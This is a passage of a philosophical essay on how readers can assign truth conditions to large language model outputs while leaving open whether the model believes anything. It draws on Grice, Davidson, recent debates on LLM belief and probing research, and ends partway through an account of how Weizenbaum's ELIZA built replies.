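# Interpreting the Output of Large Language Models Without Attributing Belief to the Model

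## How listeners connect truth conditions and beliefs in ordinary speech

When a person says "Madrid is the capital of Spain", a listener who knows English usually learns two things. The first is that the sentence is true only if Madrid is the capital of Spain. The second is that the speaker believes it is. Listeners learn both together so regularly that they seldom separate them, though they can when they have a reason to, for example when the speaker is an actor on stage or a pupil reading aloud from a textbook.

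The same sentence can also come from a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text, and often other data, that produces text one small unit at a time. A reader who gets "Madrid is the capital of Spain" from an LLM understands it at once, knows what would make it true, and can check it in an atlas. Whether the program believes anything about Madrid is a separate and disputed question. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people usually understand beliefs as mental states, so the controversy over whether AI systems have minds extends to whether they believe anything. Most readers interpret the text and leave the question of belief open. A comparison with human speech best shows what is unusual about this, because philosophers have worked out in some detail how meaning, intention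 and belief are related when people speak.

An LLM works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical settings to make the program better at predicting the next token in its training texts. Developers then usually train it further to give useful answers. In use, the program takes the text so far, computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. After "The capital of Spain is", training has made "Madrid" very probable. People who accept this description still disagree about whether such a system has beliefs.

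### Propositions, beliefs and two sorts of meaning

A proposition is what a sentence expresses on a particular occasion of use, and it can be true or false. The occasion matters because the same words can express different propositions. "It is raining" is about Monday's weather in Madrid when spoken there on Monday, and about Tuesday's weather in Berlin when spoken there on Tuesday. The truth condition of a sentence, as someone uses it on an occasion, is how the world would have to be for it to be true. Someone can know a truth condition without knowing whether the sentence is true. For example, a person who has never looked at a map of Spain understands "Madrid is north of Toledo" and knows what to look for on the map.

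Belief is the state of taking a proposition to be true, and it guides inference and action. A man who believes that it is raining will conclude that the washing on his line is getting wet, and if he minds, he will fetch it. Chalmers places belief in a larger family of attitudes that people take towards propositions. A cricket follower may believe, hope or fear that Australia will win the Ashes, or merely suppose it to see what would follow, and she will behave differently in each case. Beliefs also persist when people aren't thinking about them, so someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Anyone who attributes a belief to a speaker is therefore claiming much more than that she said certain words.

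"Meaning" also has two senses. Sentence meaning is what the words express under the conventions of the language, given the context. Speaker meaning is what a speaker intends to communicate by an utterance. The two are the same in the Madrid case, but they differ in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Paul Grice*, in which someone remarks of an acquaintance, "He has not been convicted of a crime yet." The sentence means only that the man has not been convicted so far. In many settings, though, hearers would take the speaker to be implying that he has committed a crime and will probably be convicted. If the man is blameless, the sentence is true but the suggestion is false, so a hearer who asks "is that true?" has to decide whether he is asking about the sentence or the suggestion.

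### Grice on what a speaker means

The standard account of speaker meaning comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose paper *Meaning* (1957) starts from two uses of the verb "mean". It is contradictory to say "those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles". Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but a passenger can add without contradiction that the bus is not full and the conductor has made a mistake. Grice called the meaning of the spots natural and the meaning of the bell nonnatural. Linguistic meaning is nonnatural, since a sentence keeps its meaning when it is false, and so a listener can understand a sentence before discovering that it is false.

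Grice explained nonnatural meaning by the utterer's intentions, adding intentions until the explanation excluded the cases he wanted to exclude. Intending to produce a belief is not enough. Someone who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder intends the detective to believe that B is the murderer, but he has not told the detective anything, and his trick works only if the detective does not see through it. Grice therefore required that the utterer also intend the audience to recognise this intention. These two intentions are still not enough. When Herod presents Salome with the head of St John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that he intends this, but Grice counted the act as openly letting someone know, which he distinguished from telling.

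A pair of pictures gave him the missing piece. Suppose a man shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being unduly familiar with Mrs X. Mr X would have become suspicious if he had come across the photograph by accident, so it hardly matters whether he recognises the man's intention. Suppose instead that the man draws the scene and shows Mr X the drawing. A drawing is no proof of anything. It will change Mr X's mind only if he takes the man to be informing him of something and not just doodling. Only in the case of the drawing, Grice held, does the man mean something by what he shows. For a speaker S to mean that *p*, on this account, S must have three intentions, nested one inside another:

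1. S intends the audience to believe that *p*.
2. S intends the audience to recognise that S intends this.
3. S intends that recognition to play a part in bringing the audience to believe that *p*.

A communicative intention is an intention to affect an audience by getting it to recognise that very intention. Ana has one when she tells Ben that Madrid is the capital of Spain. She intends Ben to believe it and to see that she is informing him. She relies on his seeing this, because the sounds she makes are in themselves no better evidence about Spain than pencil marks are about Mrs X. Grice added that the recognition must give the audience a reason to respond, and not simply cause a response. If someone blushed whenever he recognised a certain grunt as an attempt to make him blush, the grunt would still mean nothing.

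Ana could have all three intentions even if she were lying and told Ben that the capital was Seville. Ben can therefore work out what she means without knowing what she believes. To infer her belief, he also has to suppose that she is sincere. The analysis does require Ana to have a fairly sophisticated mind, since she has intentions about what Ben will recognise about her intentions, but she does not have to rehearse them. Grice thought that conscious plans of this kind were comparatively rare, and that without them hearers presume a speaker intends to convey what people normally convey with those words. Hearers need a good reason to accept that she is using the words in some other way. Where doubt remains, they turn to the context. For example, if a man calls for a "pump" at a fire, they can infer that he does not want a bicycle pump.

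Grice was also inclined to think that speaker meaning is more basic, so that what an expression means in general depends on what people mean, or should mean, by it on particular occasions. He admitted that this was controversial and that some cases fit awkwardly. For example, a traffic light's change to red means that the traffic is to stop, but it sounds odd to say that somebody, such as the city corporation, meant this by that particular change. Grice still thought there was some sort of reference to somebody's intentions.

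### Davidson's radical interpretation

Ben can presume that Ana means what people normally mean because he already speaks her language. The philosopher Donald Davidson wanted to know what could put a listener in that position. Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, divides Davidson's problem into two questions: what knowledge would be enough to understand another person's speech, and what evidence, described without relying on the notion of meaning, could support that knowledge? Davidson set out his answer in his essay *Radical Interpretation* (1973). The interpretation is radical because the interpreter starts without knowing what any of the speaker's words mean.

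Davidson took over the set-up from his teacher W. V. O. Quine, who had imagined a linguist compiling a translation manual for an unknown language. A manual of that kind pairs sentences with sentences. A person could learn from one that "Es regnet" matches "Il pleut" and still have no idea what either of them means. Davidson's interpreter pairs sentences with conditions in the world, and she does so by stating when they are true. For a German sentence about snow she wants to reach this result:

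"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

On the left she mentions a German sentence. On the right she uses a sentence of her own to describe snow. She cannot draw up a list of such results for the whole of German, because there is no end to the sentences a German speaker can understand. What she needs, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, is a finite set of statements about words and about ways of combining them, from which the truth condition of each sentence follows. She also has to allow for sentences whose truth depends on who utters them and when. Her target for the German sentence about rain is therefore the following:

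"Es regnet" is true when spoken by S at time t if and only if it is raining near S at t.

*Davidson*, a Philosophy Forum discussion of Davidson's essay, works through his example of a man called Kurt, who utters the words "Es regnet". The interpreter cannot assume she knows what Kurt's words mean or what he believes and intends, since these are what she is trying to find out. Davidson did let her assume one thing about Kurt's psychology, which is that she could tell from his behaviour when he holds a sentence true. To hold a sentence true is to take it to be true, whatever it may mean. This is a modest assumption, because she can notice that a stranger accepts a sentence without knowing what he is accepting. She does have to notice more than the utterance, since Kurt might say "Es regnet" in a play or as a joke without holding it true.

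She observes that Kurt, who belongs to a community of German speakers, holds "Es regnet" true on Saturday at noon, and that it is raining near him at that time. One such observation proves little, so she collects more observations of Kurt and his neighbours, on wet and dry days. If the pattern lasts, she concludes that these people hold "Es regnet" true when, and only when, it is raining near them.

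The generalisation describes when people accept the sentence. To work out when the sentence is true, the interpreter also has to consider what they believe. Lepore and Ludwig explain in *Davidson* that a speaker holds a sentence true on the basis of what he takes it to mean and what he believes. Davidson called holding true a "vector of two forces". The interpreter observes their combined result and has to work out both the meaning and the belief from it. "Es regnet" may mean that it is raining, and Kurt may accept it because he believes that it is raining. But it could also mean that the sun is shining, if Kurt has the strange habit of believing that the sun is shining whenever it rains. He would accept the sentence on the same occasions either way, so the interpreter's record of wet and dry days would be exactly the same.

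Davidson's solution was to hold one of the unknowns roughly fixed and solve for the other. Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, traces this idea to Frank Ramsey's decision theory. Ramsey faced a problem with the same structure, because the bets a person accepts depend both on how likely she thinks the outcomes are and on how much she wants them. Davidson held belief fixed through his principle of charity, which tells an interpreter to read speakers as largely right and consistent by the interpreter's own standards.

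He later separated the two parts of the rule. The part that concerns consistency he called the principle of coherence. An interpreter who assumes that Kurt does not accept flat contradictions can begin to find the logical words in his language: if he never accepts "Es regnet" and "Es regnet nicht" at the same moment, "nicht" is a good candidate for "not". The part that concerns being right he called the principle of correspondence, under which the interpreter takes Kurt to be responding to the same features of the world that she would respond to in his place. Rain is falling on Kurt in plain view. In his place she would believe that it was raining, so she supposes that he believes it. With the belief settled, the meaning follows, at least provisionally. Lepore and Ludwig set the inference out as a step from a sentence of the form

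S holds *s* true at t if and only if *p*

to one of the form

*s* is true in S's language, when spoken by S at t, if and only if *p*.

If *s* is "Es regnet" and *p* is "it is raining near S at t", the second line becomes the sentence the interpreter was looking for. The interpreter can reject the hypothesis about sunshine because it would make Kurt wrong about the weather every time it rained near him.

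A single result of this form shows little by itself. "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" is also true, since snow is white and grass is green, but it does not explain what the German sentence means. Davidson replied that the evidence bears on the interpreter's theory as a whole. A theory that connects the word "Schnee" with grass will give the wrong result when somebody points at a snowdrift and says "Das ist Schnee". The interpreter's results must also hold as laws, which cover what people would say in circumstances she has not yet met. Davidson accepted that even then more than one theory would fit all the evidence. This did not alarm him, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares choosing between such theories to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

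Davidson held that charity is a condition of interpreting anyone, not just generosity towards Kurt or a bet that he is well informed. On his view, an interpreter can identify a disagreement only against a background of massive agreement, so she could not interpret someone whose beliefs she thought were mostly wrong. Ellis objects that this assumes minds are open to interpretation, an assumption for which Davidson gives little independent argument. The objection weakens Davidson's larger claims about the nature of belief, but it does much less damage to charity as a working method, which needs only the assumption that people standing in the rain generally know it is raining.

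### When Kurt is wrong about the rain

On Sunday the sky is clear, but a neighbour's sprinkler is spraying Kurt's window. Kurt is indoors and sincerely says, "Es regnet". The interpreter is in the garden and can see the sprinkler. The truth condition she has worked out is that Kurt's sentence is true if and only if it is raining near him at that time. It is not raining, so his sentence is false.

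Reinterpreting "Es regnet" to mean that water is running down a window would make Kurt's Sunday remark true, but it would not fit how he and his neighbours use the sentence on other days. His neighbours accept it in open fields, with no window nearby, and Kurt rejects it on dry days when he is washing his own windows with a hose. Charity doesn't require the change either. Under the principle of correspondence, she should credit Kurt with the beliefs she would have in his chair, and from there the sprinkler looks like rain. She concludes that he believes, falsely, that it is raining. Her conclusion gains support if he picks up an umbrella, opens the door, sees the sprinkler and takes the sentence back, as a man with that belief would.

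The interpreter has kept the truth condition of "Es regnet" the same and attributed the mismatch entirely to Kurt's belief. Davidson thought the concept of belief was for explaining such mismatches. "Error is what gives belief its point," he wrote, in a line that Ellis quotes. As long as interpreter and speaker agree, she can match his sentences to the weather with little thought about his beliefs, because she assumes they are the same as hers. She needs to mention his beliefs when he holds a false sentence true.

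Ben knows English, and when he listens to Ana he takes her words in their normal sense, without the work of radical interpretation. In 1973 Davidson claimed that "all understanding of the speech of another involves radical interpretation", but Ellis reports that Davidson later gave this up and denied that his account threw direct light on how people come to understand each other in real life. Davidson's account explains how the sounds people make could be evidence for one meaning and against another, and that explanation requires beliefs. The same is true of the version the philosopher David Lewis published in 1974. As Chalmers describes it, Lewis's interpreter may use every physical fact about the speaker, while Davidson's may use only behaviour. Lewis's interpreter still has to work out the speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings.

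Suppose an LLM produces the sentence "It is raining in Madrid". A reader can understand its truth condition as easily as Ben understands that of Ana's sentence, and can check a weather report to find out whether it is true. But Davidson's interpreter starts from sentences that somebody holds true, and an LLM can output a sentence without anything holding it true. The interpreter then works out what the sentences mean by assuming that the speaker's beliefs are mostly correct, an assumption that is empty if the speaker has no beliefs. Davidson thought that a creature without beliefs could not be saying anything. If belief and meaning are the two unknowns, how can a reader assign truth conditions to a text whose producer may have no beliefs?

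## What it means to set belief aside

Davidson's interpreter has to attribute beliefs to Kurt because she starts out not knowing his language. A reader who gets an English sentence from an LLM already knows what English speakers use the words to say. Philosophers disagree about whether the reader is entitled to give the words their usual meaning when no person chose them. But readers do this all the time, and they can do it without forming any view about what the program believes.

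To set belief aside, or to bracket it, is to interpret an output without affirming or denying that the model believes what the output says. The reader decides what proposition the output expresses without relying on any view about whether the model believes it, even if he has one. For example, a philosopher who has argued for years that computers believe nothing can ask a chatbot how much sugar goes into a sponge cake and consider only whether 200 grams is the right amount. He can then accept the answer, reject it or look it up, since these are his own responses to the proposition. He stops setting belief aside if he concludes that the chatbot was lying, because lying requires believing something other than what one says.

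### Five stances towards one sentence

Suppose Ana, in Madrid, asks a chatbot about trains and it outputs "The last train to Toledo leaves at 21:50." Given her question, the sentence is true if and only if the last train from Madrid to Toledo that evening leaves at 21:50. She gets to the station at 21:40 and finds the last train left at 21:30, so the sentence was false, whatever she thinks about chatbots. She could take any of five stances towards the program that produced it.

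| Stance | What Ana holds about the program | How she describes the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Full belief | It believed that the last train left at 21:50. | It had a false belief and passed it on to her. |
| Quasi-belief | Its behaviour fits that of something that believes this. She leaves open whether it really does. | It had a false quasi-belief, so she expects the same error if she asks when to set off for the station. |
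| Pretence | She plays along as if a person had written to her. | In the make-believe, her informant was wrong. |
| Denial | It has no beliefs about trains. | The sentence is false, and no false belief lies behind it. |
| Setting belief aside | She makes no claim about its beliefs. | The sentence is false. |

At the station, Ana blames the sentence whether she denies that the program has beliefs or only sets belief aside. But denial is a claim about the program, and she would have to take it back if the program turned out to have beliefs. She makes no such claim when she sets belief aside. Pretence also requires her to imagine a speaker.

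Attributing a quasi-belief to the chatbot is similar to setting belief aside, because it is neutral about whether the chatbot really believes anything. But it commits Ana to a claim about how the chatbot behaves. If the chatbot gives the time of the last train as 21:50 in one conversation, 20:15 in the next and 22:10 in a third, it probably has no quasi-belief about the last train. Each of the three sentences still has a definite truth condition, and Ana can check them all against the timetable.

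Long before chatbots existed, people could understand words without assuming that the speaker believed them. When an actor announces that the king is dead, the audience follows every word without concluding anything about the actor's own views. When an interpreter at an international meeting translates a Spanish delegate's words as "I cannot support this amendment," the English-speaking delegates learn what the Spanish delegate thinks, and they don't need to know whether the interpreter agrees. A grammar book prints "The train has already left" to illustrate a tense, and pupils understand the sentence although nobody, including the author, believes it of any train.

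An LLM's output is not quite like any of these. The actor and the interpreter have beliefs of their own, and their listeners can attribute the belief in question to someone else, the character or the delegate. Nobody believes the grammar book's sentence, but it isn't about a particular train or time, so there is nothing to check. The answer Ana received can be checked, because she gave the city, the destination and the evening in her question. Theatregoers and delegates also know why the speaker's own belief doesn't matter, while most people who use a chatbot have no settled idea of what is going on inside it.

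### Denying belief and affirming it

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) is a well-known early warning against crediting LLMs with beliefs. In Shanahan's example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering system built on an LLM, and gets the same answer. Alice might remark that both of them knew, but Shanahan doubted that "knew" has the same sense in the two cases. The program at the core of BOT computes which words are likely to come next, and knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" even though the resulting phrase states no fact to be known.

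Shanahan allowed that it makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs. He answered no for a system as simple as BOT, because he held that a belief about the world must be one its holder can revise in light of evidence from the world. He took no position on whether BOT's words had meaning, so a reader could accept his whole argument and still give the sentence about Burundi its usual truth condition.

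In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explained that he was concerned with when the word "belief" is appropriate. He disowned the view, which some readers had attributed to him, that LLMs cannot believe anything because they are just predictors. He held that the word originally applied to creatures that find things out and change what they do. A person who is asked whether a nearby pot is full of water can go and look, but a chatbot that only exchanges text cannot. He added that the word needs fewer caveats as a system gains vision, web access, the ability to run code or a robot's body. Many chatbots now search the web and run code, so by his criteria the case for caution is weaker for them than it was for the text-only BOT.

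Other sceptics deny belief more flatly, often pointing to the strange mistakes LLMs make. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, reply that a failure counts against a capacity only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. LLMs have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", but the program may receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. They compare this to a limit of perception. People also make predictable mistakes. Many people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer without noticing that the ark was Noah's.

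Sceptics also argue that an LLM only predicts the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this rules out belief only if prediction and belief are competing explanations and prediction is the better one. Neurophysiology can explain why a man reached for his umbrella, but few people would conclude that he did not believe it was raining. Next-token prediction can also explain any output after the fact, so it gives little help in saying which outputs to expect. Grzankowski and colleagues defend a "modest inflationism" rather than the claim that LLMs have rich mental lives. They think people can attribute beliefs and desires to LLMs in an undemanding sense, for example as internal states with the right content and the right causal role, but they urge more caution about consciousness. Their argument is a good answer to quick denials of belief, but a more careful sceptic will ask whether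 a state that meets these undemanding conditions is really a belief, and can dispute their reply that it is a leaner kind of mental state.

Chalmers has proposed a vocabulary for discussing what a chatbot "thinks" while this dispute goes on. He starts from interpretationism (also called interpretivism), the view that a system has beliefs if its behaviour is well explained by attributing them. He observes in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) that most philosophers do not think this is enough for belief, so he uses the definition for quasi-belief instead. A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behaviour is interpretable, under an appropriate scheme, as that of a system believing *p*, whether or not it actually believes *p*.

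Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's remark that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has one about the layout of the apartment. Congdon thinks the notion applies too easily to be much use, since a user can reverse a chatbot's quasi-beliefs by telling it to act as a villain. Chalmers responds to worries about unstable behaviour by arguing that interpretation needs only a core of consistency, which he thinks current models have. The disagreement matters to someone who wants to predict what a chatbot will do next, but not to someone who only wants to know what a sentence means, because the villain's sentences are as easy to understand as the assistant's.

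The boldest defence of full belief comes from Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*. They argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with knowledge, beliefs, desires and plans. Their argument has two premises:

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. Asked for the capital of France, it tells the user that it is Paris.
2. Mental features are connected. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering is an action, actions need intentions, and intentions bring goals.

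Anyone who grants the observation about Paris has to accept the rest or break one of the connections. The obvious way to avoid accepting the rest is to say that people speak loosely when they report that a chatbot answered them, as they do when they say dinner will be ready in an hour. Cappelen and Dever reply that loose speakers back down when challenged. But if someone says she had a fascinating conversation with Claude about the future of work, and a friend asks whether Claude really conversed with her, she says yes and supplies details. Cappelen and Dever give a similar reply to fictionalists, who think that users are playing a game of make-believe. Children can decide that the broom is now a dragon instead of a horse, but nobody decides that today "Madrid is the capital of Spain" will count as a question about Hitchcock films.

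These replies do not apply to a reader who sets belief aside, since she is neither exaggerating nor pretending. She can also question whether answering requires understanding. People say that a timetable answered their question, and will stand by it, but they do not think the timetable knows anything about trains. Cappelen and Dever could point out that ChatGPT, unlike a timetable, can respond to corrections and suggest a later train. That is a large difference, but they would have to argue that it amounts to the difference between believing and not believing, whereas the first premise was supposed to rest on simple observation.

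### The evidence about model beliefs

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein consider both whether LLMs represent the world internally and whether they are disposed to act as beliefs and desires would lead them to. Most of their discussion is about representation. They set out to refute several sceptical challenges, including the claim that a program given only text could not understand prompts about the external world. They are more tentative about action, where they think the crucial question is whether LLMs' outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. They found LLMs' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

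Even clear evidence that a model represents something would not show that the model believes it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out the easiest argument for belief, which is that LLMs know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. But a mind also contains representations that are not beliefs, and the paper distinguishes beliefs by the standard of correctness that applies to them. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of Germany has made an error, but a novelist who imagines it has not.

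What would a representation have to be like to count as a belief? Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on matters about which the model ought to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: if it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
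- Uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- Use: it guides what the model outputs.

Researchers look for such representations with probes, small separate programs that take some of the LLM's internal activity as it processes a sentence and predict from this alone whether the LLM represents the sentence as true. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported probes that did this with high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the test sentences contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had therefore detected something other than truth, though the models might still have had beliefs that these probes missed.

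In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked at behaviour instead. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether a given player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result. Each case came with 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. Several of the decisions were equivalent for anyone trying to get the best expected result. For example, one prompt told the model to act if the probability was above one third, another told it that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and another offered it a bet at two to one.

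Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to estimate a single number for each case. They interpreted this number as the model's degree of belief and used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Weaker models' decisions also shifted with the wording, and models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt presented the choice as a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

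They also asked whose beliefs these would be. They had two of the models reason about the same case several times, and sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So even a reader who is convinced that models have beliefs should hesitate to infer what "the model" believes from one conversation.

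Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful term for predicting what capable models do, but they grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and deny that they are evidence of belief. An interpretationist would find the results impressive, while someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness, or a life among physical things, could take the sceptic's position. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, likewise trace the disputes about LLMs to deep disagreements over the nature of language and cognition. Experiments alone will not resolve those disagreements, and Ana has to leave for the station before they are settled. Even if she settled on a theory of belief and found that her chatbot satisfied it, she would still need to check a timetable. Researchers who study deception by AI systems have less freedom to leave the question open, because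 deceiving someone means misleading them knowingly.

### Whether interpreting an output already attributes belief

If interpretationism is true, it may seem that a reader cannot leave the question open at all. The objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a system's behaviour is well explained by attributing beliefs to it, then it has those beliefs.
2. A reader who interprets an LLM's output treats its behaviour as explicable in that way.
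3. Therefore, a reader who interprets the output has already attributed beliefs to the LLM.

Interpretationism is attractive because it does not require a believer to be conscious or to have any particular internal mechanism. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) explains that it correctly separates people, whose behaviour is well explained by beliefs and desires, from apples, whose behaviour is not. The paper applies the same test to LLMs that use newly invented names and finds some evidence that LLMs have beliefs.

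Critics think the test is too easy to pass. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that it leads people to ascribe too many mental states to artificial systems. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes a pure version, on which being interpretable is enough for belief, from a supplemented version, on which it is enough only under further background conditions. One motive for adding conditions is that some pure versions might credit thermometers with beliefs. On a supplemented version, someone must show that LLMs meet the conditions before concluding from their interpretability that they have beliefs. But the paper concludes that all viable versions credit language agents, which are systems built around LLMs, with beliefs and desires, so it would be unwise to rely on the extra conditions alone to avoid attributing belief.

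If pure interpretationism is correct, the weak point is the premise about what readers do, because "interpret" covers two different activities. Ana works out what some words mean, using her English and the question she asked. An interpretationist explains a system's behaviour by considering a great deal of it and looking for beliefs and desires that make sense of it. Smolin and Wilder needed a model's answers to many prompts before they could estimate its degree of belief about a single patient. Either activity can happen without the other. Ana can read a notice on a wall without explaining anything the wall does, and a chess player can predict that a computer will move its queen because it "wants" to save her, even though there are no words to interpret.

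Interpreting a text and attributing beliefs to the system that produced it can also lead to different results. If a user tells a chatbot to write as someone who believes the earth is flat, it may output "The earth is flat." The sentence means that the earth is flat, but the best explanation of the system's overall behaviour may be that it believes the earth is round and is following an instruction. Interpretationists need to allow for this difference because they also have to make sense of human liars and actors.

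*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly separates the truth conditions of an LLM's words from the model's intentions. It discusses the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, who applies Ruth Millikan's theory of language to LLMs. On Millikan's theory, a form of words has truth conditions when it performs its function by mapping onto the world. The overview argues that even if LLMs produce words in this way, this would not show whether they do so intentionally, so the theory cannot justify attributing mental properties to them.

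The conclusion would not follow even if readers did treat LLMs as interpretable systems in the fuller sense. The chatbot might then in fact have a belief about the last train, but Ana could still have no opinion on whether it did, just as people drank water for centuries with no opinion about hydrogen. She would give up her neutrality if she started to explain the output. If she says that the chatbot gave 21:50 because it thought the summer timetable was still in force, she attributes at least a quasi-belief to it, and she needs more evidence for that than one sentence of output.

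### Davidson's claim that only a believer can speak

Davidson's own work raises a more direct threat, because he argued that speech depends on belief and that belief depends on life with other speakers. His essay "Thought and Talk" (1975) and his later papers on what he called triangulation supply the first three steps below. The remaining steps apply them to LLMs:

1. Only a creature with beliefs can mean anything by its words.
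2. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, and so understands that it could be mistaken.
3. It can acquire that concept only by communicating with others about a world they share.
4. An LLM has not done so.
5. Therefore, an LLM means nothing by its words.
6. Therefore, its outputs have no truth conditions for a reader to work out.

A simple case shows what Davidson meant by triangulation. A small girl says "dog" when a dog walks into the room. If we consider only the girl, she could be responding to the dog, to the light reaching her eyes or to the activity in her retinas, since all three cause her to say the word. Her father also sees the dog, and he sees her reacting to it. The dog is the common cause of their responses, and Davidson thought that her word could be about the dog only if there was such a common cause. Triangulation also allows for mistakes. If she calls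 a fox a dog, her father will disagree, and she can learn that what she takes something to be may differ from what it is.

In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson applied these ideas to machines. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think with a test. In it, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Davidson objected that typed messages hide how the machine's words are connected with objects and events around it, and that without observing this connection the interrogator cannot tell whether the machine means anything by its words.

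The requirement that believers have the concept of belief is open to doubt. A dog that chases a cat and then barks at the wrong tree seems to believe, falsely, that the cat is up there, though the dog probably has no concept of belief. Davidson knew the example and held that the dog, strictly speaking, has no beliefs. Many people will find that conclusion harder to accept than the claim he used to support it. It is also unclear that mistakes can be discovered only in communication, since an animal that jumps for a branch and misses has discovered something. Davidson answered that real surprise involves noticing a contrast between what one believed before and what one believes now, and so requires the concept of belief. A critic can reply that the animal need only change its expectations, without having any thoughts about them.

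Whether an LLM has failed to triangulate depends on the system it is part of. In 2022 Shanahan used the same word for the human ability to settle disagreements by consulting the world, and he held that an LLM in isolation lacks it. He was more guarded about an LLM that helps to control a robot, but thought the robots of the time used language in too limited a way to compare with people. A chatbot that receives live video of the dog in front of its user, calls it a fox and accepts her correction has at least part of Davidson's triangle. Davidson would probably have wanted to know whether the chatbot had learned its words through exchanges like this one, and LLMs mostly learn theirs from text.

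Even if the argument succeeds as far as the fifth step, and an LLM means nothing by its words, the sixth step still needs a defence. In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and by chance turns it into an exact physical replica of him. The replica goes home and talks to his friends, who notice nothing odd. Davidson denied that it means anything by the sounds it makes, because it has never learned a word by encountering what the word applies to. But if the replica produces the sentence "Your house is on fire", a friend knows what would make that sentence true in English, and she should go and check. "Thought and Talk" itself gives her some support. Davidson argued there that once people understand a sentence they can use it for almost any purpose, so its meaning does not depend on the purpose behind a particular use. He called this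 the autonomy of meaning.

His later essay "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs" (1986) is less helpful to Ana. The title comes from Sheridan's Mrs Malaprop, whose hearers understand that she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Davidson concluded that what words literally mean on an occasion depends on how the speaker intends her hearers to take them, and that shared conventions are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. If he is right, words that nobody intends in any way have no literal meaning on that occasion, and Ana has merely read her sentence as if an English speaker had produced it. His theory of interpretation also assigns truth conditions to sentences "when spoken by S at t", and Ana's sentence has no speaker.

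Davidson's arguments therefore give a strong reason not to call an LLM a speaker. They count against its text being meaningful only if we also accept that words on a particular occasion get their meaning from whoever, or whatever, produces them. The example of Mrs Malaprop supports that claim for speakers who depart from common usage. It gives weaker support when the text follows common usage and the reader relies on what "train", "last" and "Toledo" mean among people who have beliefs and share a world. If Davidson has persuaded Ana, she can stop saying that the chatbot told her when the train left and still read its sentence as English.

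## The ELIZA effect and how it differs from understanding a sentence

Ana can read her chatbot's sentence about the last train as English without concluding that the chatbot understands her. Many people who exchange messages with a program come to feel that it does understand them. The tendency to credit a program with understanding, feeling or other mental traits because it produces language is called the "ELIZA effect", after a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s.

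### How ELIZA produced a reply

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program of the same name that let a person converse with a computer by typewriter. The program itself contained only general procedures for taking sentences apart and putting new ones together. A separate script supplied the keywords to look for and the rules to apply to them. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns patients' remarks back to them.

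Weizenbaum traced what happens when the user types "You are very helpful":

1. The program scans the sentence from left to right and finds one keyword, "you". As it scans, it swaps first-person and second-person words, which gives "I are very helpful".
2. It tries the first pattern listed under the keyword: any words, then "I remind you of", then any words. The sentence doesn't fit.
3. It tries the second pattern: any words, then "I are", then any words. The sentence fits, and the program divides it into four parts, which are an empty part, "I", "are" and "very helpful".
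4. It takes the first reply listed under that pattern, "What makes you think I am", adds the fourth part and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".

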